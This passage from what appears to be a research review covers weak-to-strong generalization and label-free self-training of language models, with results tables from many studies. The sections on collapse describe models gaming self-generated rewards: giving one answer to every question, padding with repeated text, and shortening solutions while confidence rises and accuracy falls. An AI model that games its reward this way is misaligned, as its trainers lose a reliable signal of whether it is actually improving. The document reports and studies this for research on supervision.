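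In the experiments so far, the supervisor labelled the same kind of data it had trained on. A human supervisor often has to judge unfamiliar material, as when a radiologist reads scans from a new machine. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) tested this situation in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, using AlexNet to label photographs corrupted in 19 ways, such as by blur, frost or noise. For 11 of the 19, plain training made the student less accurate than AlexNet.

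Jeon and colleagues then compared several remedies on three image datasets with natural shifts: wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue slides from new hospitals, and satellite images from a later period. The remedies included the confidence loss, a chain of intermediate models, and an adaptive confidence loss that Guo and colleagues proposed for vision models in *Vision Superalignment* (2024). The adaptive version adjusts the balance between the weak label and the student's own prediction during training, instead of using a fixed α. As in the image experiment by Burns and colleagues, the supervisor was AlexNet and the student was a linear classifier on top of a frozen DINO model.

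The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs. ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, serves as the comparison without a shift.

| Dataset | Supervisor | Plain training | Confidence loss | Adaptive version | Chain | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no shift | 54.90 | 66.83 | 68.26 | 67.88 | 65.72 | 74.49 |
| Wildlife, new locations | 43.83 | 46.82 | 47.97 | 47.92 | 48.76 | 94.76 |
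| Tissue slides, new hospitals | 66.90 | 67.83 | 68.90 | 67.85 | 70.84 | 97.93 |
| Satellite images, later period | 26.18 | 25.68 | 24.75 | 25.57 | 25.97 | 59.72 |

The confidence loss raised the student's accuracy by 1.1 to 1.4 points on three of the four datasets. On the satellite images, it lowered accuracy by almost a point and left the student with the lowest accuracy of all. The supervisor was right only about a quarter of the time on those images, and plain training had not produced a student that beat it. A student trained on such poor labels makes few correct predictions for the confidence loss to reinforce.

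The adaptive version never beat the fixed one where the fixed one helped. On the satellite images, it lowered accuracy less than the fixed one did, as one would hope from a loss that can reduce its own influence, but it still lowered it.

The chain did best on all three shifted datasets and worst on ImageNet. This fits the expectation that staged bootstrapping should help only when direct training recovers little of the gap. Plain training had a PGR of about 61% on ImageNet but at most about 4% on the shifted datasets, which left a chain much more room to improve on it there. Even so, the gains were small compared with the remaining gap. On the wildlife photographs, the chain left the student 46 points below its ceiling.

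In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, whether the confidence loss improved on plain training depended on the supervisors. With three supervisors of different designs, the confidence loss lowered average accuracy on the shifted datasets from 42.80% under plain training to 41.18%, below the supervisors' own average of 42.04%. With supervisors trained on different subsets of the data, it raised average accuracy from 46.34% to 46.92%, still below the supervisors' 47.40%.

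### Language models of up to 70 billion parameters

The same study offers a test of the model-size explanation, because its largest student had 70 billion parameters. The models classified the sentiment of Amazon reviews and answered multiple-choice medical exam questions. In the shifted versions of these tasks, the reviews came from new reviewers, and the supervisor was trained on Indian medical exams before labelling American ones.

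The table gives PGR in percent, averaged over three runs. The second column gives the accuracy gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, in percentage points.

| Task and models | Gap in accuracy | Plain training | Confidence loss | Adaptive version | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, no shift, Llama 1B to 8B | 1.6 | 31.0 | 17.3 | 17.7 | 20.0 |
| Reviews, no shift, Qwen 0.5B to 7B | 1.7 | 52.6 | 27.4 | 23.1 | 36.0 |
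| Reviews, shifted, Llama 1B to 8B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.5 | −7.4 | 10.6 |
| Reviews, shifted, Qwen 0.5B to 7B | 4.4 | 30.4 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 32.6 |
| Reviews, shifted, Qwen 0.5B to 14B | 9.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 41.3 | 39.2 |
| Medical, shifted, Qwen 0.5B to Meditron 7B | 1.9 | 17.9 | 30.5 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| Medical, shifted, Qwen 0.5B to Meditron 70B | 10.7 | 17.5 | 17.2 | 14.6 | 15.2 |

Plain training beat the confidence loss in six of the seven comparisons and beat the adaptive version in all seven. The differences are smaller than they look, because PGR magnifies small changes in accuracy when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is narrow. On the unshifted reviews with Qwen models, the fall in PGR from 52.6 to 27.4 is less than half a point of accuracy. The confidence loss won only on the medical questions with a 7-billion-parameter student, by 0.3 points. The supervisor scored 25.7% on those questions,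 about chance for four options, and the ceiling was only 27.6%.

The two rows with wide gaps in accuracy are more informative. In both, the confidence loss and plain training gave almost the same results. By EleutherAI's rule of thumb, a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 20,000 times as much computation as one with 0.5 billion, roughly 80 times the ratio in its own experiment. If size alone decided whether the loss works, this pair should have shown at least some benefit.

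These results do not show that the original result was a fluke. The gap is still hundreds of times narrower than the widest one that Burns and colleagues tested, and the supervisor had almost no skill at the medical task. The reviews are rated from one to five stars, whereas Burns and colleagues developed the loss for two balanced classes. The results do show that adding the confidence term does not improve every large student.

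### Letting the student choose between supervisors

The method that Jeon and colleagues themselves propose, called RAVEN, uses the student's judgement differently. Several weak supervisors label every example, and the student trains on a weighted average of their labels. The student's predictions determine the weights. Because cross-entropy is linear in the label, the loss splits into a sum:

loss = θ₁C₁ + θ₂C₂ + … + θₘCₘ

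where θᵢ is the weight of supervisor i and Cᵢ is the cross-entropy between the student's predictions and that supervisor's labels. Lowering the loss shifts weight towards whichever supervisor agrees best with the student.

Like the confidence loss, this could reinforce an early mistake, because an untrained student might give more weight to a supervisor just because the two happen to make the same errors. Jeon and colleagues therefore train first with equal weights, using only the examples on which all the supervisors agree, and then let the weights change. This resembles gradually increasing α in the confidence loss, but it also gives the student better labels to start from, since unanimous labels are more likely to be right.

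On the shifted image datasets, RAVEN with three supervisors averaged 51.5% accuracy, compared with 49.7% for equal weights throughout and 47.2% for the confidence loss with one supervisor. RAVEN also had the highest PGR of any method on all seven text comparisons. On the shifted reviews with Qwen models, for example, its PGR was 85.9% with the 7-billion-parameter student, compared with 29.2% for equal weights. In most runs, the student ended up giving the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, although it had no access to correct labels.

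Some of the advantage comes from having more supervisors, since averaging three sets of labels removes some of their individual errors. Compared with weighting the supervisors equally, the student's choice among them added about two points of accuracy on the image data. The student has less influence than under the confidence loss because its target always lies within the range of the supervisors' labels. It can pick the best supervisor but cannot correct a mistake they all make.

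### Asking the strong model for new answers

In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) give the strong model a much larger role. They argue that training on weak labels has a built-in limit, and that researchers should have the strong model rewrite the labels before training on them.

The main example is teaching a model to talk like a pirate. The weak model, Falcon 7B, had the right style but often got its facts wrong. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. GPT-3.5, after training on such answers, picked up the weakness as well as the style. Asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", the trained model promised in pirate language to provide some and then gave none. The original GPT-3.5 had answered the same question easily.

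Somerstep and colleagues analyse a simplified version in which the student is a linear model that fits the weak labels while a penalty of strength η keeps it close to the original strong model. If the weak model's labels have a systematic error of size w, and the original model is off by s because it has not learned the desired style, then

expected squared error ≥ [1 / (1 + η)]² w² + [η / (1 + η)]² s²

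The full bound has another term, which is never negative. With w, s and η all equal to 1, the error is at least 0.5, however much data there is. Raising η reduces the first term but increases the second, so no setting removes both, and the average of two biased answers is generally still biased.

The result is weaker evidence about the confidence loss than it may seem. The penalty ties the student to its original average behaviour, whereas the confidence loss reinforces whatever answer the student currently favours and can push the student to certainty. Somerstep and colleagues also point out that their problem has continuous outputs, which do not fall into the well-separated groups that self-training relies on. Answers to yes/no questions may fall into such groups.

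In Somerstep and colleagues' alternative, the strong model sees a few weakly labelled examples in its prompt, infers what kind of answer is wanted, and answers the remaining questions itself. They then train the strong model on these answers. Given examples in pirate language, GPT-3.5 named Paul Newman in the same style. They also used the method to improve the mathematical reasoning of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini and to teach them a way of explaining things.

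The weak labels now only indicate the task, and the content comes entirely from the strong model. This works with free-form text, which the confidence loss is poorly suited to, but it gives up any correction the supervisor could have provided. The approach assumes the strong model is already capable of the desired behaviour, so where the strong model is wrong and the supervisor is right, the rewritten label will usually be wrong.

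### What the tests needed that real supervision would lack

Researchers scored all of these experiments with correct labels, and some of them, including Burns and colleagues, also used correct labels to develop their methods. The disagreement formula shows why α is hard to set without correct labels. Researchers without them can measure how often the student and supervisor disagree, but not which is more accurate, and that determines whether to side with the student.

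Intensive tuning can produce results that do not carry over. In Anthropic's 2026 project, AI agents found methods that use the strong model's own judgements differently from the plain confidence loss. One of their top methods made no clear difference on Claude Sonnet 4.

Stopping rules that don't use correct labels are also biased. Burns and colleagues (on the language tasks) and EleutherAI both chose when to stop training by checking the student against held-out weak labels. A student that correctly disagrees with its supervisor does worse on this check, so the rule tends to select points in training where the student copies its supervisor more, and it may understate what the confidence loss could achieve. However, this is likely to be the only kind of check available when nobody knows the answers.

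Many questions that matter for safety have one answer much more often than the other, unlike the questions in the balanced language datasets. Suppose that 1% of the programs a model reviews are malicious, and that researchers match the share of the student's predictions counted as "yes" to the share in the weak labels, as Burns and colleagues advise for unbalanced data. If the supervisor misses the only malicious program in a batch of 32, all the weak labels in that batch are near zero. None of the student's predictions then counts as "yes", even if the student ranked that program as the most suspicious. The confidence term pushes the student towards "no", as the weak labels do, so the balancing rule prevents the student from disagreeing with the supervisor's mistakes on rare cases like this one.

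## Training on a model's own confidence without any labels

Setting α to 1 in the confidence loss removes the weak labels, so the model trains only on its own predictions. Since 2025, researchers have run nearly the same experiment on language models, mostly to improve mathematical reasoning. A model that improves this way must already have had the knowledge, because its training included no information about which answers were right. If the model collapses instead, the weak labels in the ordinary confidence loss were probably necessary.

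The match is inexact because Burns and colleagues gave their students a new output layer. At α = 1, such a student could not learn which output means "yes", whereas in the reasoning experiments the written question specifies what kind of answer to give.

### Confidence as a reward

Reinforcement learning for reasoning normally relies on problems with known answers. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes the solutions with above-average rewards more likely. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, scores each solution against the others:

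advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

Label-free training changes only the reward. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, reward a solution for low entropy, averaged over its T tokens:

reward = −[H(p₁) + H(p₂) + … + H(p_T)] / T

where p₁ is the model's probability distribution over possible first tokens, and so on. Suppose four solutions have average entropies of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. Their advantages are 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26, so training makes the two most confident solutions more likely, whether or not they are correct.

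Majority voting is the main alternative. Each solution gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the group's most common final answer, which makes that answer a kind of hard pseudo-label. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads. Let p be the probability of the majority answer, and let β be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. The model that is optimal for one round of rewards has

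new p = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each full step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If that factor is 2, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 57%, then 73%, then 84%. Real training covers only part of each step but moves in the same direction. He et al. conclude that if the majority answer never changes, the model ends up giving it every time.

This training helps on problems where the model's most common answer is right and hurts where it is wrong. If the model starts out giving the right answer 40% of the time and two wrong answers 30% each, its accuracy on that problem rises to 100%. If it starts out giving the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 50%, its accuracy falls to 0%. If training affected each problem separately, the model's final accuracy would equal the share of problems on which its majority vote was right at the start. Sampling many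 solutions from the original model and taking the majority vote would give the same accuracy without training.

### How much of the gain is formatting

Prabhudesai and colleagues tested the entropy reward on six instruction-tuned models from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The benchmarks covered school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH500, AMC and AIME) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

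Automatic graders look for the final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so a model can score higher just by putting its answers in the right place. To check for this, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained the same models with a reward for correct formatting alone. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged here over the six models.

| Benchmark | Before training | Format reward | Confidence reward |
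|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.3 | 79.0 | 80.7 |
| MATH500 | 58.9 | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| AMC | 31.5 | 34.7 | 38.6 |
| AIME | 7.2 | 9.7 | 12.8 |
| GPQA | 23.5 | 29.1 | 31.9 |
| All five | 39.9 | 42.7 | 45.6 |

The format reward alone produced about half of the average gain. The confidence reward did better in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, so formatting is unlikely to explain the whole gain. However, on every benchmark except GSM8K, the models trained on the test questions, though without the answers. On GSM8K, which has separate test questions, the confidence reward beat the format reward for only three of the six models, and by more than one point for only one of them.

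When Prabhudesai and colleagues trained one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with rewards decided by coin flips, its average score across the benchmarks rose from 50.2% to 52.8%. It also reached 52.8% with the format reward, 55.9% with majority voting and 57.7% with the entropy reward.

*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gain, from a far smaller experiment. The researchers had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write solutions to a single mathematics problem, such as one about the pressure of wind on a sail, and minimized the entropy of its tokens directly, without reinforcement learning. After ten steps, its accuracy on MATH500 had risen from 53.0% to 78.8%, and its average over six benchmarks from 29.2% to 51.1%. The six included logic puzzles, where it rose from 1.0% to 17.4%, and programming, where it rose from 48.9% to 65.1%. One mathematics problem cannot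 teach a model to program, so the model must already have had most of this ability.

The method still needed some labeling, because Gao and colleagues chose a problem that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and finding one requires the correct answer. Average scores could also differ by a factor of two between runs with identical settings. On other models, the average over four mathematics benchmarks rose from 29.6% to 37.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 43.1% to 44.5% for its instruction-trained version and from 23.6% to 24.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. It fell from 44.1% to 39.1% for a model that had already been trained with rewards for correct answers.

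In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated formatting from correctness by sorting Qwen2.5-3B's answers to nearly 500 MATH500 problems. The model had no instruction training.

| Training steps | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

A grader that insists on the right format would have seen an improvement of 28 problems by step 20, although the model was finding no more right answers than before. By step 40, it had lost 30 of them. (The paper prints a total of 235 right answers at step 40, but its own counts show that it swapped the totals for right and wrong.)

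### When accuracy turns down

The decline at step 40 was typical. Zhang and colleagues trained three models of up to 4 billion parameters with three different confidence rewards, and accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then fell, eventually below its starting level. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found the same rise and fall with majority voting. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 hard mathematics problems, their model at first improved as fast as one trained on correct answers, but its performance peaked at about three quarters of the other model's final level and then deteriorated.

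| Experiment | Training data | Reward or loss | Turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1 problem | Token entropy | Peak at about 10 steps |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7,500 problems | Three confidence rewards | Peak at about 20 steps, or 2,560 problems |
| Shafayat and colleagues | 17,398 problems | Majority vote | Peak at 400 to 600 steps, or 6,400 to 9,600 problems |
| He and colleagues | About 17,000 problems | Most stable settings they found | Collapse at about 1,000 steps, or four passes |

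The models' confidence or self-generated reward kept rising while their accuracy fell. He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty for moving away from the original model and the number of solutions per problem. These choices changed when training deteriorated, but they almost never prevented it.

A model can earn the highest possible majority-vote reward by giving the same answer to every question. Shafayat and colleagues found that their model did almost exactly this after the collapse, writing essentially random text followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the problem. The reward and the model's distance from its original version both jumped just as accuracy began to fall.

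Other rewards lead to other shortcuts. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens favours short solutions. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for ten tokens and 0.00003 for a hundred. He et al. saw answers get shorter under this reward. Averaging the entropy over tokens removes the advantage of short answers, but models trained this way padded their answers with repeated text, which is very easy to predict. Models trained with majority voting or self-certainty declined more slowly. Self-certainty rewards a model for making its next-token probabilities as uneven as possible.

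Zhang and colleagues also noticed that models used words such as "but", "wait" and "because" less often. These words often mark a change of direction or a further step of reasoning. In Qwen3-1.7B, their frequency fell by more than a third over 80 training steps. Dropping some of them may help a model whose rambling answers exceed its length limit, but a model that drops too many settles on its first idea.

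### What predicts a gain or a collapse

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model's entropy before training predicts whether it will improve. They tested this by averaging the weights of a base model and its instruction-trained version in different proportions. The mixtures that started with an entropy of 0.49 or more improved clearly, while those at 0.44 or below improved little or not at all. This fits the formatting result, since high-entropy models also tend not to have learned how to present an answer yet.

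How long the improvement lasts seems to depend on how often the model's most likely answer is correct. High entropy does not predict it. He and colleagues compared base models with versions trained further on worked examples. The base models started with higher entropy but collapsed sooner. With the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, almost none of the self-assigned rewards were correct by step 200, whereas a version trained on a stronger model's reasoning stayed above 80% throughout. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40.

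He et al. turned this into a test of a model's existing knowledge. They train the model on majority votes and record the step at which fewer than 1% of its rewards are correct. Across seven models, those that took longer to reach that step also gained more when they later trained on correct answers. The test used less than a fifth as much computation as that training. Finding the step requires knowing which rewards are correct, although He et al. claim that the test needs no correct answers. A sudden jump in the model's reward or in its distance from the original model might serve as a substitute.

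The difficulty of the training problems matters for the same reason. Shafayat and colleagues used the model's votes, without any labels, to select the third of DAPO on which those votes agreed most. Training on this easier subset avoided collapse for three passes and came close to the results of training on the whole set with correct answers. On the full set, they could also stop training before collapse by checking accuracy on 1% of the problems, but this required known answers for those problems.

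Training on small datasets avoided collapse almost regardless of accuracy. When He et al. trained one model for 600 steps on subsets of DAPO, it remained stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. The model trained on 32 problems moved only about half as far from its original version as the one trained on 512. Most of the benchmarks Prabhudesai et al. used had fewer than 512 questions, which may explain why they saw steady gains on instruction-trained models where Zhang et al. saw few.

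### Why sharpening can help where the model is wrong

He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding low entropy. In 22 cases, the model only became more certain of the answer it already favoured. In the other three, its answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

Training on a wrong answer to one problem could correct the answer to another. He and colleagues picked six problems on which the model's most confident solutions were mostly wrong. After training on any one of the six, the model solved two other problems it had previously failed. Those two were favourable choices, because the model's most confident solutions to them were already mostly right. But accuracy on two competition benchmarks also rose after training on 32 problems for which nearly every majority vote was wrong.

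*The Entropy Enigma* (Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect in image classifiers. Practitioners often adapt a trained classifier to unfamiliar images, such as noisy ones, by minimizing the entropy of its predictions on those images. The usual explanation was that confident predictions tend to be right, so strengthening them helps. Press and colleagues removed every image that the classifier initially got right, 45% of the total, and adapted it to the rest. Accuracy on separate images still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 when they removed nothing. It rose by 7.9 points even when they also removed every image whose correct class was among the classifier's top ten guesses.

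They explain this through the classifier's embeddings, the lists of numbers it converts images into before choosing a class. Entropy minimization pulls the embeddings of the new images into tighter clusters. At first these clusters lie close to the embeddings of training images from the same classes, so an image displaced by noise can move back towards its correct class, even if the classifier had misclassified it. After many more steps, the clusters remain tight but drift away from the training images, and accuracy falls.

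The evidence for this is correlational. During the rise, accuracy improved more where clusters tightened more (a correlation of 0.70), and during the fall, it dropped more where they drifted further (−0.79). Press and colleagues did not test whether accuracy would hold up if the clusters were kept in place. The experiment also does not establish that reasoning models change in the same way, though Shafayat and colleagues observed a sudden movement away from the original model that is consistent with this. The explanation does identify a gap in the entropy loss, which rewards tight clusters wherever they are and does nothing to keep each cluster attached to its original meaning.

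### Searching for labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, avoid drift by leaving the model unchanged while they look for labels. Instead of sharpening each prediction separately, they search for a whole set of labels that predict one another and do not contradict one another. They score a set as

score = a × sum of ln P(label | its example and all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

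where P is the pretrained model's probability and a, usually between 20 and 50, sets the balance. The sum is high when the model can infer each label from the rest, which suggests that all the labels follow a single concept. The search has five steps.

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick an example, show the model the other labelled examples in its prompt, and take the label it considers most likely.
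3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent ways of labelling both and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Accept the change if the overall score rises. If the score falls by d, accept it with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks. A fall of 10 has a 37% chance at T = 10 and a chance below 1% at T = 2.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then train the model on the resulting labels.

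The search can revisit old labels, so early mistakes need not become permanent. Starting from eight wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately.

Simple rules determine which labels contradict each other. Two different answers to the same mathematics question cannot both be true, and two replies cannot each be better than the other. Without such a rule, the search can make every label predictable by labelling everything "true". When Wen and colleagues removed the rule for comparisons of chatbot replies, the search almost always did this.

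The table gives the accuracy of Llama models after training on labels from different sources. The model had 8 billion parameters for mathematics and 70 billion for the other tasks.

| Task | Searched labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct) | 75.1% |
| Is this claim true? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct) | 81.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's judgement each) | 65.2% |
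| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct) | 77.0% |

People got only about 60% right on the last task, so their labels would have been a weak supervisor in the sense of Burns and colleagues. Wen and colleagues also used searched labels to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels. It scored better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. Another Claude reward model scored the assistants, so this comparison is less independent than the others.

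Accuracy alone does not explain why the searched labels work. When Wen and colleagues prompted models with labels that were equally accurate but had random mistakes, the models did considerably worse. The researchers suspect that the searched labels better match the model's own understanding of the task.

They also designed a task that the method should fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the word "sun", and that poem always counted as better. The model was told only to judge which poem was better. The labels that the method found were no more accurate than guessing, because the model's own idea of a good poem, however coherent, contains no information about one person's preference for poems that mention the sun.

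Wen and colleagues describe their method as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak supervision altogether. This discards useful information. In the poem example, a supervisor that chose the sun poem only 70% of the time would still reveal the rule, provided its mistakes were random. Consistency cannot replace that information when the wanted concept isn't salient. Other researchers stress-tested this limit in 2026.

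### What carries over to the confidence loss

The confidence loss also depends on the student's first answers, because once α exceeds 0.5 it strengthens whichever answer the student already favours on an example. Reinforcing one answer can still correct the student's answers to other examples or make them wrong.

Total collapse is much less likely while weak labels remain in the loss. Suppose the labels are half "yes" and half "no", all hard, and the threshold is fixed at 0.5. At α = 1, a student can reduce its loss to zero by always answering "yes". At α = 0.75, the mixed targets for that student average 0.875 and its loss cannot fall below 0.38, whereas a student that reproduces the labels can still reach zero. Batch balancing also prevents the student from always giving the same answer. Neither safeguard helps with a smaller group of questions on which the student and the supervisor make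 the same mistake.

Shafayat and colleagues tested something close to a fixed supervisor by storing majority votes from the original model and using them as labels throughout training. The labels were no better than the model's own first judgements, but training remained stable and accuracy was comparable to the peak reached with constantly updated votes. Fixed labels can therefore prevent a collapse even if they don't come from a better source. The confidence loss combines fixed weak labels with a self-target that changes at every step, so only part of its target is fixed.

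The formatting gains do not carry over to yes/no tasks. The student models in Burns and colleagues' work had two outputs and no answer format to learn, so any performance the confidence loss recovered came from choosing better answers. Those models also could not produce shortened or repetitive text. Both complications would return if someone applied the loss to free-form answers.

Overconfidence probably carries over, because even correct labels don't prevent it. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for correct answers. The model became more confident in both right and wrong answers, and the difference in confidence between them narrowed. Adding a reward for low entropy made this worse, while rewarding high entropy reduced it. When Jin and colleagues kept entropy near its starting level, accuracy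 on one competition benchmark rose more than it did without that control, so the model didn't need to become more certain to become more accurate.

The safe weight on a model's own confidence may also depend on the model's size. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes adding an entropy-minimizing term to training on human preferences. The term kept training stable for a 1-billion-parameter model. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, small weights stalled learning, large weights made the model over-optimize its objective, and no weight in between gave steady improvement. A value of α chosen on small models may therefore not suit a larger student.

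## Tests in which the errors are built in on purpose

Suppose a supervisor and a student answer the same 1,000 yes/no questions. The supervisor gets 700 right, the student gets 750 right, and they give the same answer to 800. These three numbers determine everything in the first column below. The second column shows a student that gets 650 right.

| | Student with 750 right | Student with 650 right |
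|---|---|---|
| Both right | 625 | 575 |
| Only the student right | 125 | 75 |
| Only the supervisor right | 75 | 125 |
| Both wrong | 175 | 225 |

Following the better student wherever it disagrees with the labels corrects 125 labels and spoils 75. Following the worse student corrects 75 and spoils 125, so self-trust helps only if the student is right in most of the disagreements.

In either case, the confidence loss does harm on the questions in the bottom row. The weak label and the student's own prediction both favour the wrong answer, so the loss makes the student more certain of it.

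In most weak-to-strong experiments, the errors are whatever mistakes a small model happens to make. To learn how the type of error matters, researchers have to introduce errors on purpose.

### Errors the student can copy exactly

Burns and colleagues did this first with linear classifiers. They ran a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family on science questions and recorded its activations. Each supervisor was a classifier that used only the first few numbers in each activation vector, and its student used all of them. The student could therefore reproduce its supervisor perfectly by ignoring the extra numbers. Each supervisor trained on 10,000 correctly labelled questions and gave hard labels to another 13,000.

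The students barely improved on their supervisors and agreed with them far more often than the supervisors were right. Agreement was still below 100%, probably because the students had limited data and light regularization.

Burns and colleagues then made a second set of labels by randomly flipping correct labels until their accuracy matched each supervisor's. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels, because no pattern in the questions predicted the flips.

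They also mixed the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some labels from a supervisor that used 300 numbers. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, because it averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones. For example, if a supervisor is 80% accurate and a tenth of its labels are flipped at random, the labels become 74% accurate, but a student like this one would still reach about 80%. If the labels were 74% accurate and all their errors were random, the student could do better than 80%.

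These experiments used plain training without the confidence term. They show how much a student's result depends on whether it can imitate the errors, even when the error rate is held constant.

### Six error patterns with equal accuracy

Burns and colleagues next fine-tuned whole language models on six sets of labels for each task. All six had the same error rate as the weak supervisor, but the errors fell in different places:

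- where a real weak supervisor made them
- on random questions
- on the longest questions
- on the shortest questions
- on the questions about which the strong ceiling model was least sure
- on the questions that the strong ceiling model answered correctly with the most confidence

If the error rate is 30%, the labels in the third set are wrong for the longest 30% of questions and right for the rest. A student can fit those labels perfectly by learning the task and then reversing its answer whenever the question is long.

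PGR and the course of training both varied widely between the six sets. With a real weak supervisor, students often improved and then began to learn its errors. When the errors fell on the longest questions, students learned them much faster. With random errors, students often kept improving until the end of training.

How quickly the student learns an error matters because the confidence loss will reinforce an error learned before α, the weight on the student's own predictions, has risen. Even so, Burns and colleagues found that the confidence loss sometimes helped with errors that were easy to imitate.

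The last two sets change how often the student is likely to be right when it disagrees with a label. If the wrong labels fall on examples where the strong model is confidently correct, the student should be right in most disagreements, and the confidence loss can preserve many correct predictions. If they fall on examples where the strong model is unsure, the student's predictions are often close to guesses, and reinforcing them should help little.

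Burns and colleagues caution that it is trivial to choose an error pattern, such as random noise, that gives good results. The errors that matter for supervising superhuman models are the ones people make, and none of the six patterns was designed to reproduce them.

### Writing the weak label into the question

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the weak supervisor's answer to every prompt, as either "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same text with "incorrect". The student could then imitate the supervisor's hard label by reading one word.

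| Training | Average PGR, original prompts | Average PGR, weak label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| With the confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

In the earlier example of a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling at 90%, a student trained with the confidence loss would reach only about 61.4% instead of 84%. Results varied around the average, and the loss still produced a worthwhile gain on several tasks but very little on most.

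The likely reason is that the student learned to copy the word before α had risen far, so its own predictions matched the supervisor's. In the opening example, the two would agree on all 1,000 questions. The loss would then have no disagreements in which to favor the student, and it would reinforce the 300 mistakes they share.

The confidence loss can keep a student from learning errors later in training, but it doesn't distinguish between the student's current answers that came from pretraining and those that came from imitation. It therefore works best with students that are slow to imitate. Future models may be quick to imitate human raters, but this test probably exaggerates the problem because those models would have to infer what a rater thinks instead of reading it in the prompt.

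### A misleading background

Errors that are easy to copy also arise without anyone writing the answer into the question. Cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so an image classifier may learn to recognize the background instead of the animal. It will then tend to mislabel a cow in a desert.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied supervisors with this kind of bias. They varied the share of unusual cases, such as cows in deserts, in both the labelled data that trained the supervisor and the unlabelled data that the supervisor then labelled for the student. The student's advantage over its supervisor tended to shrink as the two shares moved apart, and could disappear.

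As a remedy, after ordinary weak-to-strong training, they select the examples about which the student is most confident and train it again on those, using a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. The method needs no information about which examples are unusual. Across ten pairs of models and several image benchmarks, it consistently improved on ordinary weak-to-strong training.

This is good evidence that a student's confidence can help against systematic errors. But Liu and colleagues' theory assumes that the student separates the animal from its background better than the supervisor does. If a student represented the background just as strongly, its most confident examples would probably include many of the wrong ones.

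### When truth is not the most salient feature

In Wen and colleagues' sun-poem test, the searched labels failed because the wanted concept was not salient to the model. A method can also fail when the model represents the truth but represents something else more strongly. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests this with datasets built for the purpose. It also tests training data in which one answer is rare, and questions that have no correct answer.

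They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters and compared several ways of getting true/false judgements from them:

- **Prompting.** The model judges a statement directly or after seeing example judgements. The examples carry either random labels or the model's own labels from an earlier round.
- **Contrast-consistent search.** The model reads each statement twice, once followed by a positive answer and once by a negative one. A linear classifier on its activations learns to give the two versions opposite, confident scores.
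- **Principal component analysis.** The classifier uses the direction along which the activations for the two versions differ most.
- **Easy-to-hard training.** The classifier trains on correct labels for a much easier task, judging whether one number is larger than another.
- **Combinations.** One version adds the easy labels to contrast-consistent search. Others pool up to 256 classifiers and weight them by their agreement with the rest or by their success on the easy task.

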